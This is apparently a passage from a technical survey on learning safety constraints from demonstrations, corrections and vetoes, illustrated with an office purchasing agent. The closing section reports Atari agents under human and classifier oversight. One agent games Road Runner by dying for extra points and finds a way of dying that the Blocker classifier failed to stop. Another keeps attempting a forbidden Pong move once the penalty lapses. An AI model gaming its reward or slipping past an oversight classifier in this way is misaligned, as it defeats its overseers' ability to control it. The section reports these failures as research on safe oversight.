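$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(\tau)]+\tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi)-\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)]-\epsilon\right)$$

In this formula, τ is a route, 𝓗 is the randomness of the policy, and θ is the set of adjustable weights in the classifier. The multiplier λ sets how heavily violations are penalized. It rises while the policy exceeds the budget ε and falls when the policy is within it. The budget has to be slightly above zero because the classifier's scores never quite reach 1, so a budget of zero would rule out every policy.

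To update the classifier, the learner compares N expert routes with M routes from the new policy and follows the gradient of the log-likelihood:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\tau^{(i)})-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\log\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau^{(j)})$$

The first sum raises the scores of what the expert did, and the second lowers the scores of what the policy did. The terms cancel where the expert and the policy do the same things equally often. In the cartoon, the policy first crosses the lower bridge, which the expert does not, so that bridge's score falls. The next policy tries the best route still open, and this repeats until the policy behaves like the expert.

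A neural network can also fit the data by forbidding everything unfamiliar, so Malik and colleagues subtract a *sparsity term* from the objective:

$$\delta\sum_{\tau}\left|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\right|$$

The sum covers both the expert's routes and the policy's. It pulls every score towards 1, so the network marks something as forbidden only if doing so explains enough of the expert's behaviour. The constant δ has the same role as the penalty α in the three-route example, and somebody has to choose its value.

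Training a new policy after every change to the classifier would be slow, so the learner reuses routes from an older policy for several updates, reweighting each step by the ratio of its new score to its old one. It stops reusing them once the old and new policies might differ too much for the reweighting to be reliable. In tests on a simulated robot, both the reweighting and the early stopping proved important.

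The experiments in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* used between one and 45 demonstrations. In the simplest, an agent on a rectangular track earns three points whenever it moves onto a marked tile. It is supposed to drive around the track, but without constraints it earns more by stepping back and forth on one tile. A single 200-step demonstration was enough to teach it to go around. The other tests used two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant, which earn reward for covering distance and can run backwards more easily than forwards. A hidden rule barred them from going more than three units behind the starting line. With 10 demonstrations for HalfCheetah and 45 for Ant, the learners matched the expert's performance.

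The runs were few but contained many steps, 10,000 for HalfCheetah and 22,500 for Ant, and the hidden rule was a single cut-off on one coordinate. A classifier trained once to separate the expert's routes from an unconstrained agent's did much worse than the new method, but a version of GAIL, an imitation-learning method, did as well on these tasks.

Malik and colleagues considered only hard constraints. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) extends the approach to soft ones. Bayesian and variational versions return a probability distribution over constraints instead of a single estimate.

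### Finding the forbidden step on a route

A route that breaks a rule usually consists mostly of permitted steps. Someone who drives across town and parks illegally has done nothing wrong until the end. The classifier update still lowers the score of every step the policy took, and only the demonstrations raise any of those scores again. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, point out that the two effects conflict on steps that the policy and the expert share. This slows training, and the classifier can end up forbidding states that the expert visited.

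One solution uses *positive-unlabeled learning*, in which some training examples are labeled positive and the rest are unlabeled. Every state in a demonstration is positive, meaning permitted. The learner then generates routes with its current policy and keeps those that earn more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point. Each of these routes probably breaks a rule somewhere, but its individual states are unlabeled.

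The learner measures how far each unlabeled state is from the nearest demonstrated ones and treats any state beyond a threshold distance as forbidden. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the demonstrated states and these distant ones, leaving out the ambiguous states in between. It also keeps the forbidden states from earlier rounds, because a policy stops producing examples of states it has learned to avoid.

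The threshold distance sets how tight the boundary is. At zero, almost everything the expert did not visit is labeled forbidden. If the office agent measured distance by price alone and used a threshold of $50, it would label a $400 chair forbidden but leave the $95 toner unlabeled, since it is $15 from an approved purchase. With a threshold of $10, the toner would be labeled forbidden too. Peng and Billard admit that choosing the threshold is tricky. For one robot, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained policy visited were forbidden.

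They tested the method on curved obstacles, which are harder to learn than a single cut-off. They used four demonstrations in two dimensions and ten in three. In another test, a robot arm could move at up to 0.58 metres per second in each of three directions, but its user wanted it to stay below 0.48 in one direction and 0.19 in another. After 30 demonstrations, the resulting policy broke the speed limits on 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the method of Malik and colleagues.

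The boundaries were less accurate than you would expect from the safety figures. In the three-dimensional task, the version that learned its policy by constrained reinforcement learning identified 94% of the forbidden region, and its policy was unsafe on only 0.5% of steps. But only 48% of what it forbade was really forbidden. The robot could still complete its task because it had plenty of room to go around the area it treated as forbidden, so a test that counted only violations would not have shown that the boundary was much too restrictive.

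### Judging steps instead of whole routes

*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* criticizes another consequence of scoring whole routes. A route's score is the product of its steps' scores, so many slightly doubtful steps can make the route look forbidden. A hundred steps that each score 0.99 give a route a score of only 0.37. Reward can also outweigh doubt. In the maximum-entropy model, a single step with a score of 0.5 halves a route's weight, but with β = 1, an extra 0.7 points of reward make up for it.

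The 2026 paper proposes an algorithm called SafeQIL, which learns *Q-values* rather than trying to recover the constraints. A Q-value estimates how much total reward will follow from taking an action in a given state. In states that resemble the demonstrations, the agent receives the task's reward. Elsewhere it receives a penalty that grows as the state becomes less familiar. SafeQIL also discourages the Q-value of an unfamiliar state from rising above that of a similar demonstrated one, so a large reward is less likely to draw the agent into unfamiliar states. An agent that has strayed can still improve its expected reward by returning to familiar states, whereas if the whole route were scored, the run would already count as a failure.

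The researchers recorded 40 human demonstrations for each of four simulated tasks, all without a violation. They compared SafeQIL with an agent trained without constraints and with several other methods, including a variational version of constraint inference. Each cell below gives the average reward followed by the average safety cost.

| Task | Human | No constraints | SafeQIL | Variational method |
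|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching goals among obstacles | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circling inside a boundary | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Pressing buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Pushing an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

SafeQIL reduced the safety cost on every task, by between 30% and 93%, but the cost remained far above the human demonstrators' zero. Its reward was also negative on the last two tasks. The variational method was safer than SafeQIL on the circling task, where the only rule was a boundary, but it did not reduce the cost when the agent had to steer among several obstacles. Forty demonstrations were not enough for any of these methods to learn the limits that the human demonstrators followed.

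### Whether a learner needs constraints at all

All the methods that infer explicit constraints are more complicated than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which infers only a reward. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024), in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the extra machinery is often unnecessary. Constraint inference can be written as three nested problems:

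$$\max_{c}\ \max_{\lambda>0}\ \min_{\pi}\ \left[J(\pi_E,\,r-\lambda c)-J(\pi,\,r-\lambda c)\right]$$

The learner looks for a cost c and a multiplier λ under which the expert does as well as possible relative to the strongest rival policy. In this objective, c and λ appear only as the product λc. If the learner may scale its cost functions freely, λc is just another cost function, so the learner can learn it directly and drop the multiplier. The problem is then inverse reinforcement learning with part of the reward already known.

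They compared the two approaches on five simulated robots with hidden constraints, most of them limits on position. Plain reward inference broke the constraints less often than a standard constraint-inference method and earned at least as much reward before the first violation. With some changes to stabilize training, it earned significantly more. The most useful change discouraged the learner from penalizing the expert's own steps, which were known to be safe.

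Hugessen and colleagues also trained on HalfCheetah demonstrations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the runs contained violations. Both methods kept violations near zero, although earlier work had found constraint inference more robust to flawed demonstrations. Reward inference earned significantly more reward in the 20% case. But the results varied a good deal between training runs, and the two methods used different algorithms to train their policies, so they do not conclude that reward inference is always better.

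Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, agree that reward inference is easier than constraint inference. They derive upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs. Ignoring differences in the other constants, the bound for constraint inference is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

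A constraint learner needs the extra samples to find out which of the actions the expert passed up would have earned more, because those are the ones it has to forbid. A reward learner only needs to find some correction to the reward that makes the expert's choices optimal.

Yue and colleagues object that such a correction may stop working when the task changes. In their example, an unsafe path has a reward of 2 and a safe path has a reward of 1, and the expert takes the safe one. A penalty of 1.5 on the unsafe path is enough to explain this choice, since it lowers that path's value to 0.5. In a new environment where the unsafe path has a reward of 2.5 and the safe one 0.5, the same penalty leaves the unsafe path with a value of 1, so the agent takes it. A hard constraint would still rule out the unsafe path, however large its reward.

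The office agent could make the same mistake with the discount website. The buyer paid $45 for paper that the website sold for $30, which an imaginary $20 surcharge on website orders would explain. If the website later offers the $95 toner for $60, the surcharge raises the price to only $80, so the agent orders it there.

Yue and colleagues tested this on four grids, making the goal more valuable and the agent's movements less predictable after training. Reward correction learned faster in the original grids but produced unsafe policies in the altered ones, where the constraint learner's violations fell to zero and its reward approached the expert's. The theoretical guarantee covers only states and actions that are forbidden in both environments. It does not hold for soft constraints, although a learned cost is still less sensitive than a reward correction to changes in the reward.

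The objection applies to an agent that adds the old correction to a new reward. Hugessen and colleagues instead recommended learning the cost by reward inference and then using it as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. This would work in the two-path example, because the unsafe path has a positive cost and a budget of zero would exclude it whatever the reward. The four grids do not test this combination. For a single fixed task, the evidence favours the simpler method. If the reward may change later, the agent should store what it has learned as a constraint rather than as a correction to the reward.

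## Getting more from very few demonstrations

An agent can sometimes infer an exact limit from only one or two demonstrations if it assumes enough about the person who gave them. Suppose an office buyer orders $100 worth of paper, when the ideal order, given bulk discounts and limited storage, would be $140. If the agent assumes the buyer would have spent $140 if allowed, it can conclude from that one receipt that the spending limit is $100. That conclusion would be wrong if the buyer always orders $100 worth out of habit, which would produce the same receipt.

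### An expert pressed against a limit

The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, or KKT conditions, express this reasoning as equations. Apart from some degenerate cases, any solution that no small permitted change could improve must satisfy them. Let f(ξ) be the cost of a run ξ, which the expert tries to keep low, and let g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 express the limit, where θ is the unknown number that sets it. For a single limit, the conditions are

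$$g(\xi,\theta)\le 0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0,\qquad \lambda\, g(\xi,\theta)=0,\qquad \nabla f(\xi)+\lambda\,\nabla g(\xi,\theta)=0$$

*Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) uses the same conditions, with extra terms for constraints the learner already knows, such as the laws of motion.

The first condition means that the expert obeys the limit. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the expert, and by the third condition it can be positive only when the expert is exactly at the limit. The fourth condition means that if moving in some direction would still lower the expert's cost, the limit must be blocking that move.

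In the office example, suppose the cost of an order of x dollars is (x − 140)² and the limit is x − θ ≤ 0. At x = 100 the slope of the cost is −80, so λ must be 80. Since λ is positive, the order is exactly at the limit, and θ = 100. If the ideal order were $60 and the buyer ordered that amount, the slope and λ would both be zero, and any limit of $60 or more would satisfy the conditions.

The lowest ceiling consistent with a single $100 receipt is also $100. But without the assumption about the buyer, $100 is only a lower bound on the ceiling, and the agent would need to see dozens of random purchases to be confident that the ceiling was close to $100.

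The assumption makes a bigger difference when the limit has more than one unknown. If the manager accepts a higher price for faster delivery at some unknown rate, the agent can't safely learn the limit from ordinary approvals, however many it sees. But if the agent knows that two purchases were exactly at the limit, one at $100 with delivery in four days and one at $120 with delivery in two, then the limit is the line through them, and the manager will pay $10 more for each day saved.

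Papadimitriou and Li (2023), in *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization*, prove a general version of this. A linear limit on n quantities can be recovered exactly from n independent states that lie on it. This requires knowing how many limits there are and which states lie on each, and both are usually unknown. Their practical method therefore adds one limit at a time, searching for limits and multipliers that bring the demonstrations as close as possible to satisfying the KKT conditions. This search can settle on a suboptimal answer.

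### From cheaper routes to optimality conditions

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, infer limits by comparing whole routes. If the expert took the best permitted route, every better route must break a limit. Their learner is given the measure used to rank routes and a model of how the robot moves, so it can generate better routes at random. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a map in which every cell the expert visited is permitted and every better route contains at least one forbidden cell. On the three-by-five grid from the first section, the only better route is the straight one, so at least one of the three cells between start and goal must be forbidden.

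The method can also allow for an imperfect expert, whose cost may be up to 1 + δ times the lowest possible. It then has to block only routes that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ. The expert on the grid took six steps, so with δ = 0.2 the method must block any route under five steps, including the four-step straight path. With δ = 0.5, it must block only routes under four steps. There are none, so the detour is no longer evidence of a constraint. A small increase in δ can therefore remove all the evidence in a demonstration.

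Cells become unmanageable for a robot arm with seven joints, so *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) instead described the forbidden region with a limited set of parameters, adding more only when the demonstrations required it. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) then replaced the sampled routes with the KKT conditions, so the expert's route no longer has to be the best of all, only one that no small change would improve. Some parameters of the cost function can also be uncertain. The method still requires a model of how the robot moves, and it must build the forbidden region out of simple pieces such as boxes.

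The 2020 method can sort states into three groups instead of returning one best guess. To classify a state, the learner first assumes that it is forbidden and checks whether any limit of the right form would still satisfy the KKT conditions. If none would, the state is certainly permitted. The learner then assumes that the state is permitted, and if no limit fits, the state is certainly forbidden. If some limit fits under each assumption, the learner is unsure. After the $100 order by a buyer who wanted $140 worth, a $95 order is certainly permitted and a $101 order is certainly forbidden. After the $60 order by a buyer who wanted no more than that, the agent is unsure about the $95 toner. A later paper in the series, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), addresses the remaining uncertainty.

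### Counterfactual KKT

The methods so far require exact equations for how the robot moves. In October 2026, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, dropped that requirement by fitting a model of the movement to the demonstrations themselves. When the learner knew the form of the limit and had only to find one number, a single trajectory was enough to make an estimate:

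| Simulated robot | What the number sets | True value | Estimate from one trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt | Lowest permitted position | −3.0 | −2.05 |
| Swimmer | Squared radius of an obstacle | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| Quadcopter | Squared radius of an obstacle | 64 | 64 |

All the errors make the learned limits too strict. The swimmer's obstacle has a learned radius of 0.22 instead of 0.20, and the ant's learned limit rules out almost a third of the permitted ground behind the starting line. The fitting procedure does not allow a limit that forbids a position the expert visited, so the ant in that run cannot have gone further back than −2.05. The learner treated the expert as if it had been pressed against the limit, when it had stopped short. Zhang and colleagues note that the ant's demonstrations also satisfied the KKT conditions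 less well, which could serve as a warning when the true limit is unknown.

ICSDICE, an earlier method used for comparison, also learns from recorded runs but needs some that may break the limit. With the limit again expressed as a single number, ICSDICE estimated −1.23 for the cheetah, which is much too tight, and −3.99 for the ant, which is too loose.

When the form of the limit is unknown, a neural network has to learn it, and demonstrations that contain only permitted states give it little information about where the forbidden ones are. Counterfactual KKT adds information from imagined runs. It takes a state from a demonstration, alters the expert's actions over the next 24 steps, and uses the learned model to predict what would happen. If the altered run would have earned more reward than the expert's, the learner treats it as evidence of a violation.

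A lemma justifies this step. Let H be the number of altered steps, G the discounted reward collected during them, and x_H the state at the end. Let V* be the most reward the expert could still collect from a given state without breaking a limit. Define the value of a stretch of actions as

$$J=G+\gamma^{H}\,V^{*}(x_H)$$

If an altered stretch has a higher J than the expert's own actions from the same state, at least one of its steps is forbidden. If every step were permitted, the expert could have followed the altered actions, continued in the best permitted way, and finished with more reward. That contradicts the assumption that the expert's run was the best possible.

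The last term prevents unwise but permitted actions from being labeled as forbidden. For example, a walking robot that lunges forward may cover more ground over 24 steps and then fall over. Judged on those steps alone, the lunge would look like an improvement that the expert must have avoided because it was forbidden.

The lemma requires an expert whose run is the best of all, a perfect model of the movement, and the exact V*. Zhang and colleagues use learned approximations of the last two, so they checked the imagined runs against the true limits. They found a real violation in 92% to 100% of the runs they selected. The lemma does not identify which step broke a limit, and training raises the average score of the whole run, so it also raises the scores of some permitted steps. Depending on the task, 75% to 100% of the individual states in these runs were truly forbidden.

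In four simulated mazes, the average overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas was 0.707, compared with 0.425 for ICSDICE. Overlap is the area in both regions divided by the area in either, so 1 is a perfect match. For every method, however, the researchers marked the highest-scoring 15% of the map as forbidden. The comparison therefore tests whether a learner can rank positions by danger, but not whether it can do the harder task of choosing the cutoff between permitted and forbidden positions.

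A second experiment, with five walking and running tasks, does address that question. Zhang and colleagues took a large set of imperfect runs and measured how much of it each learned boundary would permit:

| Task | Truly permitted | KKT conditions only | Imagined runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with a speed limit | 77% | 99% | 0% | 68% |
| Ant with limits on joint speed | 63% | 89% | 0% | 53% |
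| Hopper with a limit on foot angle | 45% | 59% | 0% | 24% |
| HalfCheetah with a limit on position | 51% | 39% | 0% | 36% |
| Walker with a speed limit | 26% | 69% | 0% | 20% |

The KKT conditions alone usually gave a boundary that was too loose, because the learner applied them only to what the expert did. With imagined runs alone, the learner had nothing to balance the evidence of violations, so it forbade everything. Using both brought the boundary much closer to the true one, although it still permitted too little on every task. Policies trained with this boundary broke the limit on 35% to 97% fewer steps than policies trained with ICSDICE.

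These neural-network results used more than a few examples, with about 30,000 steps of expert data for each maze and about 50,000 steps, in 50 runs, for each robot task. The single-trajectory results depend on somebody telling the learner what kind of limit to look for. The method also needs an accurate reward, and the reward's slope matters as much as its value because the slope appears in the KKT conditions. With a learned reward that matched only the true reward's values, HalfCheetah broke its limit on 134 of every 1,000 steps. Training the learned reward to match the slope as well reduced that to 51.

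### Several tasks under one limit

Demonstrations can also rule out more possibilities when they come from different tasks that share a limit. On the grid, one detour leaves 224 possible forbidden areas, and two repeats of it would rule out none of them. Suppose instead that two more experts each have to cross from the top row to the bottom row, one in the second column and one in the fourth, and both go straight down. Their paths show that two of the three cells between the original start and goal are open, so the centre cell must be the closed one. Only three cells in the bottom row are still in doubt, which leaves eight possible areas.

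Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, extend the nested optimization from the previous section to K tasks:

$$\max_{c}\ \min_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_K}\ \max_{\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_K>0}\ \sum_{i=1}^{K} D_i(c,\pi_i,\lambda_i)$$

Here D_i is the expert's score on task i minus the score of a rival policy π_i, where the score is the task's reward minus λ_i times the cost c. Each task has its own known reward, expert and multiplier, but all tasks share the cost. Training alternates between finding the best policy for each task under the current cost and changing the cost to penalize what those policies do and the experts do not. The learner can no longer forbid everything one expert did not visit, because some of it may lie on another expert's route, which the shared cost must allow.

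One experiment used a maze with ten goals, each a separate task, and a simulated four-legged robot that could walk through the walls for a penalty. From one goal's demonstrations, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate boundary for each goal and then combining the ten, by averaging them or taking the strictest, did not work either. The learner approximately recovered the maze only when it trained a single boundary on all ten tasks.

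To identify any possible constraint exactly, the learner needs as many different experts as there are state-action pairs. The constraint must limit what each expert does, and no expert can be a mixture of the others. The small grid has 15 cells and four moves, so it would require 60 experts. Kim and colleagues regard exact recovery as too strong a goal, because an agent needs to know the boundary only in places it has a reason to visit.

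The weaker condition is that past and future tasks are random draws from the same source. For runs of T steps, the agent's violations on a new task exceed the expert's by at most (ε̄ + 3ε)T on average, and its reward falls short of the expert's by at most 2εT. Here ε̄ shrinks with further training and ε shrinks with more tasks, but halving ε takes four times as many tasks. These bounds hold with high probability. Because they cover only the average over tasks, an agent could satisfy them while breaking the limit badly on one unusual task. They also don't cover tasks from a different source, so an office agent that had learned from stationery orders would have no guarantee when it first had to book a flight.

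### Mixing safe demonstrations

All of these methods require knowing what each expert was trying to achieve. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces CoCoRL, a method that doesn't require this. It uses the fact that, for many limits, any average of permitted behaviours is also permitted.

Suppose the office spent $200 on stationery and $40 on couriers in one month, and $60 and $180 in another, and the manager was satisfied with both. The agent does not know the rules, but assumes that each one caps some weighted sum of the two amounts. The average of the two months, $130 on stationery and $110 on couriers, must also be acceptable, because if neither month exceeded a cap on a weighted sum, their average cannot exceed it.

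For a policy π, let μ(π) be the expected total of each feature, with later steps discounted. From k safe demonstrations, CoCoRL builds the region

$$S=\left\{\pi:\ \mu(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\mu(\pi_i),\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i=1\right\}$$

The *convex hull* of the demonstrations is the smallest region without dents that contains them all. A standard algorithm turns the hull into a list of linear limits, and the agent can then maximize any new reward within those limits. The construction does not use the experts' rewards, and the experts need not be good at their tasks as long as they are safe.

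The hull can be much too tight. With only the two months above, it is a line segment on which total spending is always $240. A month with $60 of stationery and $40 of couriers lies outside it, so the agent would refuse to spend less than before. The agent cannot rule out a required minimum, such as one in a contract with the courier company, because both months are consistent with it. A third example, with $20 of stationery and $30 of couriers, would bring the cheaper month inside the hull. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger region is safe without further assumptions, because for any policy outside the hull, some set of limits forbids it and still permits every demonstration.

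The hull contains the agent's best permitted policy only if the demonstrations include the corners of the true region. For a region with 100 corners, the worst-case formula requires about 15,200 demonstrations by optimal experts to keep the chance of falling short at 5% or less. In a driving simulator, the agent needed about 200 demonstrations to drive well. When the hull was small, the agent occasionally found no policy within it and defaulted to standing still before the intersection.

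Safety depends on choosing features so that the limits are weighted sums of them. If one driver passes a tree on the left, another passes it on the right, and the only feature is the car's average position, the method could treat driving into the tree as safe because the tree lies halfway between the two demonstrations. A feature that records collisions would solve this problem. The guarantee also covers only expected totals, so a single run can still exceed a soft limit.

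Kim and colleagues object that CoCoRL can only repeat mixtures of what the experts did, which may work badly in a new task. The objection holds when there is a separate feature for every state and action. With broader features, many different policies have the same feature totals, and in the driving simulator an agent that had seen only left and right turns could still go straight ahead.

Lindner and colleagues also give a reason for caution about inferring a reward, which is the simpler alternative. Suppose the manager allows neither of two suppliers more than half of the orders, so the only permitted policy is an even split. Any reward that makes an even split optimal must value the two suppliers equally. Sending every order to the first supplier is then also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

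### Experts who want different things

Records from a real office would mix the purchases of several people. Suppose one buyer cares mostly about price and another about speed, and neither ever uses a certain cheap but slow website. The thrifty buyer's behaviour is good evidence that the website is banned, but the hurried buyer's is no evidence, because that buyer would have avoided it anyway. An agent that treats the two as one person with average tastes may miss this difference.

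Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate the experts by type and find their shared limits at the same time. Their method, MOCI, repeats three steps. First, it estimates how likely each run is to have come from each type of expert. Second, it updates each type's preferences to fit the runs that probably came from that type. Third, it adds forbidden states one at a time, as Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm does, but scores each candidate on the runs of all the experts together.

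One test of MOCI used twenty unlabelled runs, ten from an expert who liked grass and ten from one who liked rocks, on a six-by-six grid where water was forbidden. MOCI recovered both experts' main preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had visited. With a lower threshold, it could also mark a tile as forbidden when the experts merely disliked it.

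There is only weak evidence that separating the experts by type helps to find limits. Over 50 sets of demonstrations, Shah and colleagues compared the full method, MOCI, with a version that assumed a single type of expert. MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden states, compared with 93.5% for the single-type version, and 86.9% of the limits it inferred were real, compared with 85.7%. Both differences were small next to the variation between sets. MOCI's error was about a tenth of that of two earlier methods, but the single-type version had almost the same error as MOCI, so most of that advantage must come from something other than separating the experts. Someone also has to tell MOCI how many types there are.

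### Careless and habitual experts

Most of these methods treat a passed-over opportunity as a sign that something is forbidden. But people pass over opportunities for many other reasons, such as not comparing prices, not knowing about a supplier, or reordering whatever they bought last time.

Random carelessness is easier to detect than a habit. A buyer may overlook the discount website on Monday and use it on Thursday, and the Thursday purchase shows that it is allowed. When Kim and colleagues added random noise to their experts' actions, the learner no longer recovered the exact limit, but its policies were as safe as the experts' and earned more. A habit is consistent, so if the buyer has never used the website, more receipts from the same buyer only strengthen the false conclusion that it is forbidden. A test with random noise does not cover this case. Demonstrations from people with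 different habits would help, and so would asking the buyer why they don't use the website.

The last column of the table covers experts who obey every limit but overlook or ignore better options. An expert who breaks a limit pushes all of these methods towards the opposite error, treating a forbidden action as permitted, because they assume that whatever the experts do is safe.

| Method | Main assumptions | Data | If an assumption fails | With a careless or habitual expert |
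|---|---|---|---|---|
| KKT conditions, form of the limit known | No small permitted change would improve the run; the reward is known | One run can be enough if it touches the limit | A wrong reward or form can move the boundary either way | The expert's usual stopping point becomes the limit: too tight |
| Counterfactual KKT with a neural network | The expert's run is the best possible; the reward is known and the learned model is accurate | 30,000 to 50,000 expert steps | Errors in the model create false violations or hide real ones | Improvements the expert overlooked count as violations: too tight |
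| Multi-task learning | All tasks share one limit; rewards are known; new tasks resemble old ones | Ten goals in the maze test | A limit that applies to only one task can disappear: too loose | A habit in one task is corrected by the others, but a habit common to all looks like a limit |
| CoCoRL | Demonstrations are safe; limits are weighted sums of known features | About 200 demonstrations in the driving test | A missing feature or an unsafe demonstration makes the boundary too loose | The agent stays safe, but the permitted region stays small: too tight |
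| MOCI | All experts obey the same hard limits; the number of types is known | 20 unlabelled runs on a small grid | The wrong number of types distorts the inferred preferences | A place that every type avoids looks forbidden: too tight |

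## Learning from corrections, vetoes and comparisons

A supervisor who watches the agent work can react when it goes too far, which gives the agent information that safe demonstrations lack. The office manager might refuse an order, stop the agent halfway through a checkout, change an order before it goes out, say which of two months' spending was better, or do nothing. The agent should draw a different conclusion from each of these responses.

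### One veto, three possible rules

Suppose the five approved purchases all came from supplier A, and none fell in the last week of a quarter. The agent proposes to buy the $95 toner from supplier B in the last week of March, and the manager refuses. There may be a price ceiling between $80 and $95, supplier B may be off limits, or the office may freeze spending at the end of each quarter.

An approval shows that the price, supplier and date were all acceptable, because any of them could have blocked the order. A veto shows only that something about the order was wrong. The agent can discard every rule that would have allowed the purchase, but the veto doesn't change the relative odds of the rules that remain, so if the price, supplier and date were equally likely explanations beforehand, they still are.

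An agent can easily generalize too far from one correction. Suppose 20% of the orders the office needs cost more than $80, 30% come from supplier B, and 10% fall in the last week of a quarter, independently of one another. An agent that refuses any order with at least one of these features will turn down about half of the orders, although no single rule would forbid more than 30%. But an agent that refuses only the exact order that was corrected may buy the same toner for $94 the next day.

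As in a teaching pair, the second example should change only one thing, starting from an order that is known to be fine:

| Second order | If the manager refuses | If the manager approves |
|---|---|---|
| $95, supplier A, mid-February | There is a price ceiling | The price alone was not the reason |
| $45, supplier B, mid-February | Supplier B is off limits | The supplier alone was not the reason |
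| $45, supplier A, last week of March | There is a spending freeze | The date alone was not the reason |

If the manager has exactly one of these rules, a refusal identifies it, and two of the three orders are always enough. With all three orders, the agent can also detect whether the manager has more than one of the rules. If the manager approves all three, the real rule must combine features, as in "no large orders from new suppliers".

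Starting from the refused order is less reliable. If the agent moved the toner to supplier A and the manager approved the order, the agent would learn that the supplier was the problem. But if the price and the date were both wrong, the manager would refuse every order that fixed only one thing, and the agent would not learn which two were at fault.

### Training a classifier to take over the vetoes

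In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person veto the actions of agents learning to play Atari games, then trained a neural network to take the person's place, since a person cannot watch an agent forever. At each step, the person saw the game and the action the agent was about to take. If the action would lead to an outcome the researchers had defined as a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. The researchers recorded every state and action, along with whether the person had blocked it, and used these labels to train the network, a classifier called the Blocker. They set its threshold to let no catastrophe through, accepting that it would also block some safe actions.

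In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. The Blocker needed only 120 labelled catastrophes, but the person had to look at many harmless frames to find them. The total time is

$$C = t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where t is the time per frame, ρ is the number of frames for each catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes needed. At 0.8 seconds a frame and 166 frames for each catastrophe, the job took about four and a half hours. The Blocker then prevented every catastrophe in Pong. It did the same in Space Invaders, where the agent was not allowed to shoot its own defensive barriers.

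This method takes a very long time when catastrophes are rare. Once the Pong agent had learned to stay away from the bottom of the screen, it tried to go there only about once in 100,000 frames. Collecting the same 120 examples from an agent that avoided the bottom this reliably from the start would take 110 days of continuous watching.

Oversight failed differently in Road Runner because the catastrophe, losing a life on the first level, could happen in many ways. Dying at the right moment also let the agent repeat the level for extra points. An early Blocker worked well until, after 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker had probably seen nothing like this in training. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 training labels and trained the Blocker again. The death rate fell from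 2 in 1,000 frames to 1 in 10,000 but never reached zero. Without oversight, it was 5 in 1,000.

Large penalties did not completely stop an agent from causing catastrophes either when nothing blocked it from doing so. After mastering Pong, the supervised agent still attempted the forbidden move in about 1% of games, and this rate dropped only when the researchers turned off learning. They concluded that the agent gradually forgets a penalty it no longer experiences, so the Blocker has to stay in place.

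Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person could prevent at the last moment. In ordinary Pong, the mistake that loses a point may come hundreds of frames before the ball passes the paddle, so a veto on the final frame would be useless.

### Which step caused the stop

An emergency stop shows when a supervisor intervened, but not which of the agent's actions they objected to. One solution is to apply a penalty at the moment of the stop and use reinforcement learning to carry it back to earlier actions. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes an earlier method of this kind, RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a human starts to take over. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 counts as 0.59 five steps earlier and 0.35 ten steps earlier. The person does not have to perform the task well after taking over, because RLIF learns from the intervention itself.

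This puts the most blame on the last step, but people take time to react. If a robot acts ten times a second and its supervisor needs half a second to respond, the offending step came five steps before the stop. When the delay is uncertain, the learner can divide the blame among the possible steps according to their probability. For example, if the delay has a 25% chance of being four steps, a 50% chance of being five and a 25% chance of being six, the steps four, five and six before the stop get 25%, 50% and 25% of the blame.

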